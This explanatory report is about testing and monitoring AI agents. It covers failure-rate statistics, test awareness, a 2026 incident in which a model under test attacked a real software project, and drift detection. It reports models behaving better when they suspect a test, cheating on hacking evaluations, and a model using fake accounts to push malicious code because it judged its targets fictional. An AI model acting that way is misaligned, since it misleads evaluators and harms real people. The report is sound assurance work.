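The agent may be much better than the bound, or even perfect. The 95 per cent means that if the agent's true failure rate were above the bound, it would pass every test less than 5 per cent of the time. The chance that this agent is above the bound also depends on how common bad agents are. Suppose every agent on the market fails on either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent of requests. If half of them fail at the higher rate, an agent that passes 300 out of 300 tests has about a 5 per cent chance of being one of them. If nine in ten do, the chance is about 31 per cent.

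One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 tests. Both bounds hold only if the vendor doesn't report selectively. If the vendor ran ten sets of 300 tests, an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one set.

The vendor's original test, with 15 wrong decisions in 500, was also less precise than it looked. The true error rate could plausibly be from 1.8 to 4.9 per cent. For the shoe shop's 10,000 requests a month, that means between 180 and 490 wrong decisions, compared with 300 from the simple calculation.

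Telling apart two systems with similar failure rates can take far more trials. Singh (2026) calculates in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a test would need about 23,000 trials on average to usually pass a system with a 45 per cent rate of unwanted events and almost always reject one with a 46 per cent rate. Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of trials.

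### Failure rates too low to test for

Refunding a pair of shoes by mistake costs little, so the retailer might accept a bound of 1 in 1,000. Aircraft designers aim for about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical systems. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish such rates.

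They also considered getting around the problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority answer. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together in only about three runs in a million. But programmers often find the same parts of a task difficult, so their programs may fail on the same inputs. Checking that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

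Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an engineer starts with no useful evidence about a system's failure rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another x hours without failing is about t ÷ (t + x). It therefore has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Similarly, an agent that has passed 300 tests has about a 23 per cent chance of handling all of the retailer's next 1,000 requests correctly. Evidence about how engineers designed and built the system can justify more confidence than this, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify claims of extremely low failure rates.

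It also takes a great deal of test driving to show that fatal crashes are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate a rate that low to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected at the American rate.

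Testing a refund agent is much cheaper than testing a car. Three million simulated conversations would cost £60,000 at an assumed 2p each, and the vendor could run many at once. Finding no failures would justify an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate only if the conversations resembled real ones and were independent tests.

### The mix of routine and unusual cases

Suppose the agent makes the wrong decision on 0.1 per cent of routine requests, such as an unworn pair of shoes returned within a week. It also gets 5 per cent of unusual requests wrong, such as a gift bought partly with a voucher and returned in two parcels. If 90 per cent of the test cases are routine, its overall failure rate in the test is:

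(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.59%

If only 60 per cent of the retailer's real requests are routine, its failure rate in use is:

(0.6 × 0.1%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 2.06%

The retailer would get about 21 wrong decisions a day instead of the 6 it expected from the test, even though the test measured both failure rates correctly and the agent did not change. A buyer who knows both rates and its own mix of requests can redo the calculation, which is called reweighting, but the figure of 0.59 per cent alone is not enough to do this.

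A large test may contain too few unusual requests to measure their failure rate well. With a 90/10 mix, 300 tests include only 30 unusual requests. An agent that fails 5 per cent of these has a 21 per cent chance of passing all 30. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 per cent on its failure rate for unusual requests. The assessor can get a better estimate by testing unusual requests more often than they occur and reweighting the results. For this agent and the retailer's 60/40 mix, the estimate is most precise when about four-fifths of the tests are unusual requests.

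To reweight the results, an assessor needs a list of the kinds of request and the share of each in real use. If the retailer already handles refunds online, the assessor can take both from last month's logs, but those logs won't contain requests that people make only when dealing with a machine. Published test results often leave out the information a buyer would need. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives a test's exact conditions or shows whether its conclusions hold more generally.

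The sum is also unreliable when somebody deliberately chooses the cases. If a fraudster finds a story that fools the agent, that story's share of real requests depends on how often he and his friends use it. A low average failure rate gives the retailer little protection from them.

### Why similar tests count for less

Suppose the assessor's 300 conversations consist of 30 situations, each in ten different wordings. If the agent treats a situation the same way whatever the wording, the assessor has in effect run 30 tests, and the upper bound is 10 per cent instead of 1. Usually the wording matters to some extent. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent tests such a set is worth with this formula:

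effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each situation, and ρ is the correlation between the results of versions of the same situation. With 300 tests, ten versions of each situation and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 55, and the upper bound rises to roughly 5.5 per cent. If the agent passed every test, the assessor cannot estimate ρ from the results and has to assume a value or estimate it from other tests.

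A language model's answers vary by chance, so running the same prompt 300 times measures how often the agent fails on that prompt, but not how it handles the next shopper's request. Singh notes that the separate actions within one task don't count as extra independent trials either. If the agent looks up an order, reads the policy and sends a payment, the assessor has one result for the whole task.

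Tests without a usable result can also distort the count. If the agent crashes in 40 of the 300 conversations and the assessor leaves them out, the rule of three can be applied to at most 260 tests. The crashes may also have happened mostly on difficult requests, which would make the remaining tests easier than the retailer's real work.

Failures with a common cause tend to happen together in use as well. An average of ten wrong refunds a day might mean none for 29 days and 300 on the thirtieth, when a sale begins and the agent misreads every discounted price. A retailer with enough staff to correct ten mistakes a day could not correct all 300 before shoppers noticed.

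### How researchers measure test awareness

A model may behave differently when it identifies its situation as a test, just as shop staff may be unusually polite to a customer they suspect is a mystery shopper. This identification, right or wrong, is called test awareness. In a test of refund handling, the clue might be a simulated customer who never makes a typing mistake, or the order number 12345. Agents with tools can find stronger clues. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite AISI's countermeasures.

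Researchers can measure a model's ability to recognise a test by asking it directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records, some from evaluations and some from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world. The researchers calculated how often each model would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

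The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. On some coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never called a record a test when asked about the motive behind it, but usually did when asked about its origin. Li and colleagues treat their method as measuring the upper limit of a model's ability to recognise tests, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

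A second approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's recent tests of models before release. In one, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model that considers this possibility has not necessarily concluded that it is being tested, and the figure comes from a single test. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models. The company said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*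 (2026).

Other tests produce much lower rates of voiced awareness. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studies how models respond to hints about what a user prefers, and finds a rate below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an "extremely low" rate in tests of whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware without writing it down. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it came from.

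Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with six models whose weights are public. They compared each model's internal activity on paired prompts, one telling it that it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. The difference gave them a signal that also separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions better than chance in all six models. Yet an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The signal's strength on a particular prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

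### Voicing suspicion and acting on it

Shop staff who suspect that a customer is a mystery shopper may say so but serve them as usual, or say nothing and be on their best behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) similarly separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. For the retailer, only acting on it affects how well the test result reflects normal service.

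Suppose the refund agent makes the wrong decision 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 90 per cent of test conversations and 10 per cent of real ones. Its error rates are:

in the test: (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 1.4%

in use: (0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 5%) = 4.6%

The arithmetic is the same as for routine and unusual requests, but the assessor can't correct the result as easily. The test contains few conversations in which the agent doesn't suspect a test, and the assessor may not be able to identify them. If the agent made mistakes 1 per cent of the time whether or not it suspected a test, both totals would be 1 per cent.

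The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* cites studies in which models that voiced awareness refused more requests and got better safety scores. Crudely harmful requests could explain this correlation, because they both look like tests and deserve refusal. Other researchers altered models' internal signals for awareness and found that this changed the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests, which is stronger evidence of an effect. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. These findings are compatible if unspoken recognition of a test affects behaviour more than mentioning it does,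 or if models differ.

A simple experiment suggests that behaviour in tests does differ from behaviour in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting shortcut, and sometimes added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1 the line made almost no difference, with 57 per cent taking the shortcut without it and 53 per cent with it. The paper calls the work very tentative, because it took a couple of days and used one artificial task. It also measures the response to an explicit announcement, which real tests don't contain. Still, a company could cheaply run the same comparison on its own agent, and the result would be more useful than a count of the agent's remarks that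 it might be in a test.

Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Investigators with access to the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored whether the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher cheema (2026) reports that it had done so in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. But cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how, or how much, the choices changed. Without such estimates, readers can't tell whether real behaviour is worse than the tests suggest, better, or about the same.

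Some evaluators have decided they can't make the correction. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside assessor that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model, because the model said so often that it was being tested that the assessor considered its tests unreliable. Declining was more useful than issuing a "pass" would have been, because readers learned that the question was still open.

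Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. They can take a real conversation, remove the assistant's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. For the refund agent, the assessor could replay last month's conversations up to the decision. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies remained even after replacing several messages, so the record may still look slightly odd to the new model. The replay also ends at the decision, because the real shopper is no longer there to dispute it.

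In October 2026, Singh proved that no finite test can limit the later harm from an AI system that behaves normally until it is certified. The proof assumes that the system can tell when certification happens, that nobody can revoke the certificate, and that nobody inspects its behaviour afterwards.

### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. If it thinks it is in a simulation, it may conclude that its actions can't hurt anybody. In July 2026, this kind of reasoning contributed to attacks on real people during AISI's tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, to find out what models can do.

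In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Those runs used unusual tasks and settings, so 9 in 43 does not estimate how often the model would take such actions when used by ordinary customers.

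Researchers at the institute then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. An assessment that only asked the model whether such an attack was acceptable would have missed the problem.

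Newer models attacked less in the comparisons that followed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised an evaluation. Both could be true, and the fall in attacks alone can't show how much each contributed. But in September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this type of attack more often in simulations than the company's earlier models had.

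Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The July incident is a good argument for this, because the model was wrong about who was real. A refund agent that pays out £5,000 because it classifies the shopper as fictional has a fault the retailer needs to know about, since a clever shopper could lead it to do the same.

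### What tests do establish

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. One conversation in which the refund agent splits £300 into two payments is enough to show that it can break the £200 limit, so the assessor needs neither a large sample nor a realistic mix of requests. The assessor must still confirm that the failure was real, because the test database or the marking might be at fault. Repeating the same prompt adds little to an estimate of the general failure rate, but it is useful here because it shows whether the agent splits the payment every time or once in fifty attempts. After a repair, the vendor can use the same conversation to check that the agent no longer breaks the limit in this way.

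Success at a difficult task can similarly show that a system has an ability, if someone has checked how it succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reads the answer from a file it wasn't supposed to open gets the same mark as one that solves the problem, so the assessor has to read the transcript as well as the score. Failure is weaker evidence, because AISI has also found that models can do more with more computing power, so a model that fails may succeed if evaluators let it use more.

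A test with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate, provided that the assessor states the conditions. For the refund agent, the assessor could defensibly write, "With 95 per cent confidence, version 4.2 makes the wrong decision on no more than 1 per cent of requests like those that shoppers sent through the website in March, if it treats real shoppers as it treated the ones in the test." The assessor could support the comparison with March by drawing the 300 cases at random from that month's logs. To support the final condition, the assessor could run the tests both with and without telling the agent that it is being tested. The bound would no longer apply if the vendor later changed the agent.

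Tests can support much stronger conclusions about some parts of the system. Suppose the retailer's payment software adds up all the refunds on an order and blocks any total above £200 that lacks staff approval. The rule is short and fixed, and nothing a shopper writes to the agent can alter it. A programmer can read the code, then test totals just below, at and just above the limit, with and without approval, and in one payment or several. A few dozen of these tests could show more about whether the limit holds than 3 million conversations with the agent.

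## How monitoring detects change after an assessment

The assessor's bound of 1 per cent covers version 4.2 of the refund agent and requests like those that shoppers sent in March. By December, the laboratory may have updated the model, the vendor may have rewritten the instructions, and fraudsters may have found a story that persuades the agent to grant a refund. The retailer has to keep checking the agent's decisions to learn whether the old result still holds.

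### What can change

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | How the retailer might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The laboratory replaces the model but keeps its name | An announcement, if there is one |
| Serving software | The laboratory changes how long the model reasons before it answers | Rarely, except by measuring |
| Instructions | The vendor adds a line asking for shorter replies | A notice from the vendor |
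| Tools | The order database starts to list prices without tax | Its own technical staff |
| Data sources | Somebody edits the refund policy that the agent looks up | Its own records |
| Users | A sale brings in shoppers who paid with discount codes | Its own sales figures |
| Attackers | Fraudsters share a story that gets refunds paid | Usually after losing money |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. A sale causes data drift. Extending the retailer's returns period from 30 days to 60 causes concept drift, because an agent that rightly refused a return request on day 45 in May would be wrong to refuse one in June.

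Drift can be expensive even if nobody changes the system. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the grocery service Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. The property company Zillow lost $304 million after its pricing algorithm failed to adjust to the housing market and overvalued the homes the company was buying.

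### Measured changes in hosted models

Most companies that use a language model rent it from a provider, which can change the model without asking them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early measurement of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

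The change in GPT-4 was more than a decline in arithmetic. The June version called 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite, and because half of them were, it scored only slightly above 50 per cent. On a test with only composite numbers, it would have looked almost perfect. It had also largely stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, even the March version got only 59.6 per cent right. A customer whose software relied on step-by-step answers would have noticed a much larger change than one who wanted a quick yes or no.

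Both of those versions carried dates, so customers could tell them apart. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that a model's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same. They tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared their October 2025 results with another project's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful ones. By October the helpful behaviours outnumbered the harmful ones by a similar margin. The name ended in "latest", which warns customers that the model may change, but an assessment from August would still have judged the product too harshly by October.

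Customers can often ask for a fixed, or "pinned", version instead, but the software that runs the model can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned model's behaviour in June and August. At the low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of runs in June and in none in August. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". One of its measures of bias halved between the two dates while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

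In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimated how often hosted models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the researchers compared the averages from adjacent 24-hour periods. They reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

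They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. None was in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. Thirty-four affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be especially stable. No provider confirmed a change, and at least one was probably a trivial adjustment to how the software splits text. The method works only where a provider reveals the probabilities, which 23 per cent of the services on one large marketplace did. But it costs about 14 cents a year per service, compared with $146 or more for the alternatives they tested, so a company could use it to decide when to run a more expensive test.

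That check would have missed some changes that customers noticed. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
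- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. It removed this on 20 April.

Programmers who used the model directly were unaffected, so an hourly test of the model would not have detected the problems. Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce them at first either. The instruction about short replies had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

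An average can also hide a fault that affects only some customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug from August 2025 that sent some requests to the wrong servers. The bug affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Once a customer's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read.

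### Eight implications for assessors

Brecker and colleagues call this tendency to change "impermanence". Between August and November 2022, they interviewed 26 experts: 14 technical specialists, eight researchers and four assessors. The interviewees described systems that change by accident, through occasional updates, or by design because they keep learning. Brecker and colleagues drew eight implications for assessment:

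1. Assessors struggle to tell desired changes from undesired ones. New training data might improve the handling of gift vouchers and worsen something that nobody checks.
2. They can't fully anticipate or test the effects of outside events, because the relevant data doesn't exist yet.
3. Complex systems are hard to explain, which makes it hard to work out what a change did.
4. Rare cases may appear only after the assessment. One health system analysed people's steps and performed well in tests, then misjudged a person whose rare illness affected their movement. The developers first blamed the hardware.
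5. Human bias can return through new data after developers have removed it.
6. A conclusion about one region or organisation may not hold in another.
7. An assessment's validity depends on users and surroundings as well as on the system.
8. Some systems are supposed to keep learning, so assessors need methods that can cope with substantial change.

The sample was small, mostly European, and included few assessors. The interviews ended in the month ChatGPT was released, so they provide little evidence about agents built on rented language models. The seventh implication applies to almost any system, but the last matters less for the refund agent, whose model doesn't learn from shoppers unless somebody retrains it.

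Brecker and colleagues conclude that an assessment shouldn't have a fixed validity period, such as three years, that ignores how quickly the system and its surroundings change. They also object to rules that keep a result valid until someone substantially alters the system. Such rules don't account for changes in the outside world, and they can encourage companies to keep an outdated system because updating it would mean paying for another assessment. Interviewees said that companies already often avoid retraining because they fear undesired changes.

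A fixed end date is useful because any buyer can check it and the assessor doesn't have to predict the future. It works best as the latest date on which the result can still be valid, combined with conditions that can end its validity sooner.

### Validity conditions and retest triggers

A validity condition is something that must remain true for a finding to hold. For the refund agent, the conditions might be that the model and instructions stay the same, that the agent handles only English requests from the website, and that at least half of those requests are routine. Retest triggers are events that break a condition or cast doubt on one, such as a new model or a surge in unusual requests. Someone has to measure the share of routine requests for the retailer to know when it falls below half.

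Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, which they warn can happen within days or weeks of the audit. Repeating the whole audit that often would be impractical, so they propose examining slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, periodically. They would review major changes and serious incidents as they occur, and use automatic monitoring for things that change quickly, such as settings and the behaviour of a hosted model.

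| Type of check | When it happens | What it would cover for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Once a year | Who can raise the £200 limit, whether staff read requests before approving them, and whether the monitoring works |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a new model, new instructions, a new payment tool or a serious incident | A new set of test conversations, including the ones that earlier versions failed |
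| Automatic monitoring | Every hour or day | Refund totals, changes in settings, and a sample of decisions |

A retest need not always cover everything. If the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting, a short set of standard tests may be enough. A new model could alter any decision, so it requires the full set of tests. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said that assessors often have to re-examine the entire system after it learns from new data, since they can't tell which parts the data affected. But the payment software's check on the £200 total works the same way whichever model sends the request, so the assessor needs to test it again only if somebody changes that software or finds a way around it.

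### How a monitoring system works

A monitoring system for the refund agent would have six steps:

1. **Log.** The retailer's software records each request, the agent's decision, the tools it used, any staff approval, and the versions of the model and instructions. Without the versions, nobody can easily connect a rise in mistakes to an update.
2. **Sample.** The software picks 20 of the day's 1,000 requests at random. Complaints alone would be a poor sample, because shoppers rarely complain when they receive too much money.
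3. **Label.** A trained employee reads the order and the policy, decides what the right outcome was, and then compares it with the agent's decision.
4. **Test.** A statistical rule distinguishes a real increase in failures from bad luck.
5. **Alert.** The system notifies a named person who has the authority to restrict the agent.
6. **Act.** That person follows a plan agreed in advance, such as sending every refund over £50 to staff and restoring the previous version, then looks for the cause.

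Companies often lack parts of this monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of 87 papers for the American standards agency NIST and three workshops for practitioners. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do after finding an anomaly. They also worried that monitoring could invade users' privacy, which is a reason for the retailer to limit access to its logs and remove card numbers from them.

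The statistical rule in step 4 has to balance missed changes, false alarms and the cost of collecting data. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the task as choosing between the hypotheses that the model has changed and that it hasn't. A more sensitive rule catches more changes but raises more false alarms, and collecting more data reduces both kinds of error but costs more. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If the retailer tested each week's results separately, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²).

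The retailer should also check that the monitor works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends comparing two samples from an unchanged model, which should show no difference, and introducing changes of known size to see whether the measurement detects them. The retailer could secretly replace 5 per cent of the sampled decisions with wrong ones and time how long the alarm takes to go off. If the monitor finds no change, its operator should report how large a change it could have missed.

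### A monitor worked through

Suppose the retailer considers a failure rate of 1 per cent acceptable and 5 per cent unacceptable. Its monitor keeps a running number, called the evidence, which starts at 1. A failure is five times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one (0.05 ÷ 0.01), so each one multiplies the evidence by 5. A correct decision is slightly less likely at the unacceptable rate (0.95 ÷ 0.99), so each one multiplies the evidence by about 0.96.

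If the evidence falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1. Otherwise, a period of good performance would delay the alarm if performance later declined. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 1,000. Five failures within 30 consecutive reviewed cases are enough to trigger it. The monitor uses a form of CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

Now suppose an update raises the failure rate to 5 per cent. The logarithm of the evidence then grows on average by:

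0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.041 per reviewed case

The alarm goes off when the total reaches ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which takes about 170 reviewed cases on average, though an unlucky retailer might need twice as many. At 20 reviews a day, that is eight or nine days. The agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and now fails on 50 of them instead of 10, so it makes roughly 340 excess failures before the alarm. If nobody checked for a year, there could be up to 14,600 excess failures.

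| Cases reviewed per day | Average time to detect a rise to 5% | Excess failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 days | 1,360 |
| 20 | 8.5 days | 340 |
| 100 | 1.7 days | 68 |
| 1,000 | About 4 hours | 7 |

Larger faults set off the alarm sooner. If the agent misreads every discounted price on the first day of a sale and gets 30 per cent of its decisions wrong, 20 reviews will usually be enough to catch the fault that day. A rise to only 2 per cent would take about 2,000 reviews on average, or more than three months, because the monitor is set to detect a rise to 5 per cent. A retailer that wants to catch the smaller rise sooner has to set the unacceptable rate lower and review more cases.

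The monitor also guarantees that, as long as the true failure rate is at or below 1 per cent and failures are independent, it will review at least 1,000 cases on average before a false alarm. The reason can be shown with a gambler who stakes a new £1 before each case and keeps betting all earlier winnings. A failure multiplies each stake by 5, and a success multiplies it by about 0.96. At a failure rate of 1 per cent the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 ÷ 0.99) = 1. After n cases, the gambler has staked £n and on average holds £n. When the alarm sounds, the gambler holds at least £1,000, because one of the £1 stakes has grown to at least that amount. In a fair game, the average amount staked by then must also be at least £1,000, and at £1 per case that takes at least 1,000 cases.

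At 20 reviews a day, this guarantees an average of at least 50 days before a false alarm, but with these numbers the actual average is nearly 70,000 cases, or more than nine years. The retailer could therefore lower the threshold to 100 and detect a rise to 5 per cent in between five and six days instead of eight or nine.

### What monitoring misses

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only half, a true failure rate of 5 per cent looks like 2.5 per cent, detection takes about 840 cases instead of 170, and the excess failures rise to about 1,700. Reviewers can also cause false alarms by rejecting correct decisions. If they wrongly reject 2 per cent of them, an agent with an acceptable failure rate of 1 per cent appears to fail 3 per cent of the time. The alarm then sounds every three or four weeks, and staff may start to ignore it.

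Reviewers disagree in practice. When two research assistants scored the same chatbot replies for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores correlated at only 0.41. The retailer can expect better agreement because refunds are easier to judge than flattery and escalation, but it should measure this by giving some cases to two people. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees also warned that reviewers can come to trust a system that has usually been right. The employee in step 3 therefore decides on the right outcome before seeing the agent's decision.

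Some failures never get a label. A fraudster's request may look the same as an honest one until the parcel comes back empty three weeks later. If reviewers skip the cases they can't decide, they may skip most of the failures. The retailer should count undecided cases separately, because an increase in them may be a sign of trouble.

Random samples are also poor at finding rare harm. A fault that affects 1 task in 10,000 occurs about every ten days at this retailer, but appears in a sample of 20 a day only about once every 500 days. Software can search all the logs for faults that are easy to define, such as a refund paid twice. But monitoring usually finds harm after it has occurred. The retailer can repay a shopper whom the agent wrongly refused, but it can't recall card details that the agent has sent to a stranger, even if it finds out the same day. It needs safeguards that prevent such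 actions.

Faults that nobody has defined are even harder to detect. An employee who checks only whether each refund was correct may not notice that the agent has begun to ask shoppers about their health. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports experiments in which fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. A single score across all the questions would not have shown this, because only some kinds of behaviour changed.

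Monitoring results also depend on the agent's settings. One model in those experiments could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed until 90 per cent of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as that share grew. If the refund agent's vendor monitored it with reasoning on and later turned reasoning off to save money, months of good results might be a poor guide to how the cheaper version behaves. The experiments involved deliberate changes to small models, so the pattern may differ in commercial ones.

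Complaints can reveal faults that a company's tests don't cover. Users noticed the problems with Claude Code before Anthropic's tests detected them, although Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The retailer could ask somebody to read a sample of complaints each week without a checklist and add any new type of fault to the reviewers' instructions.

### Continuous auditing and the EU's monitoring duty

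Certificates depend mostly on periodic checks. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, points out that traditional audits usually happen every six to twelve months, which leaves long periods in which nobody would notice a new fault. Some schemes, such as AIUC-1, retest more often, every quarter. The institute's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* describes a method that ties certificates to monitoring.

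The method has two phases. In the first, the company identifies the system's risks, turns them into quality requirements, and sets up the tools to measure them. In the second, software continually collects evidence, such as data sets, performance results and measures of robustness, and puts it into a standard format. An external auditor assesses this evidence and reports to an authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate.

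For the refund agent, "large refunds need approval" could be measured by an hourly count of orders with more than £200 in refunds and no staff approval. The threshold would be zero, so one such order could trigger a review of the certificate. "The agent treats shoppers fairly" would be much harder to measure. A company might instead track something easy to count, such as whether average waiting times are equal, and get a continuously updated certificate that doesn't show whether the agent treats shoppers fairly.

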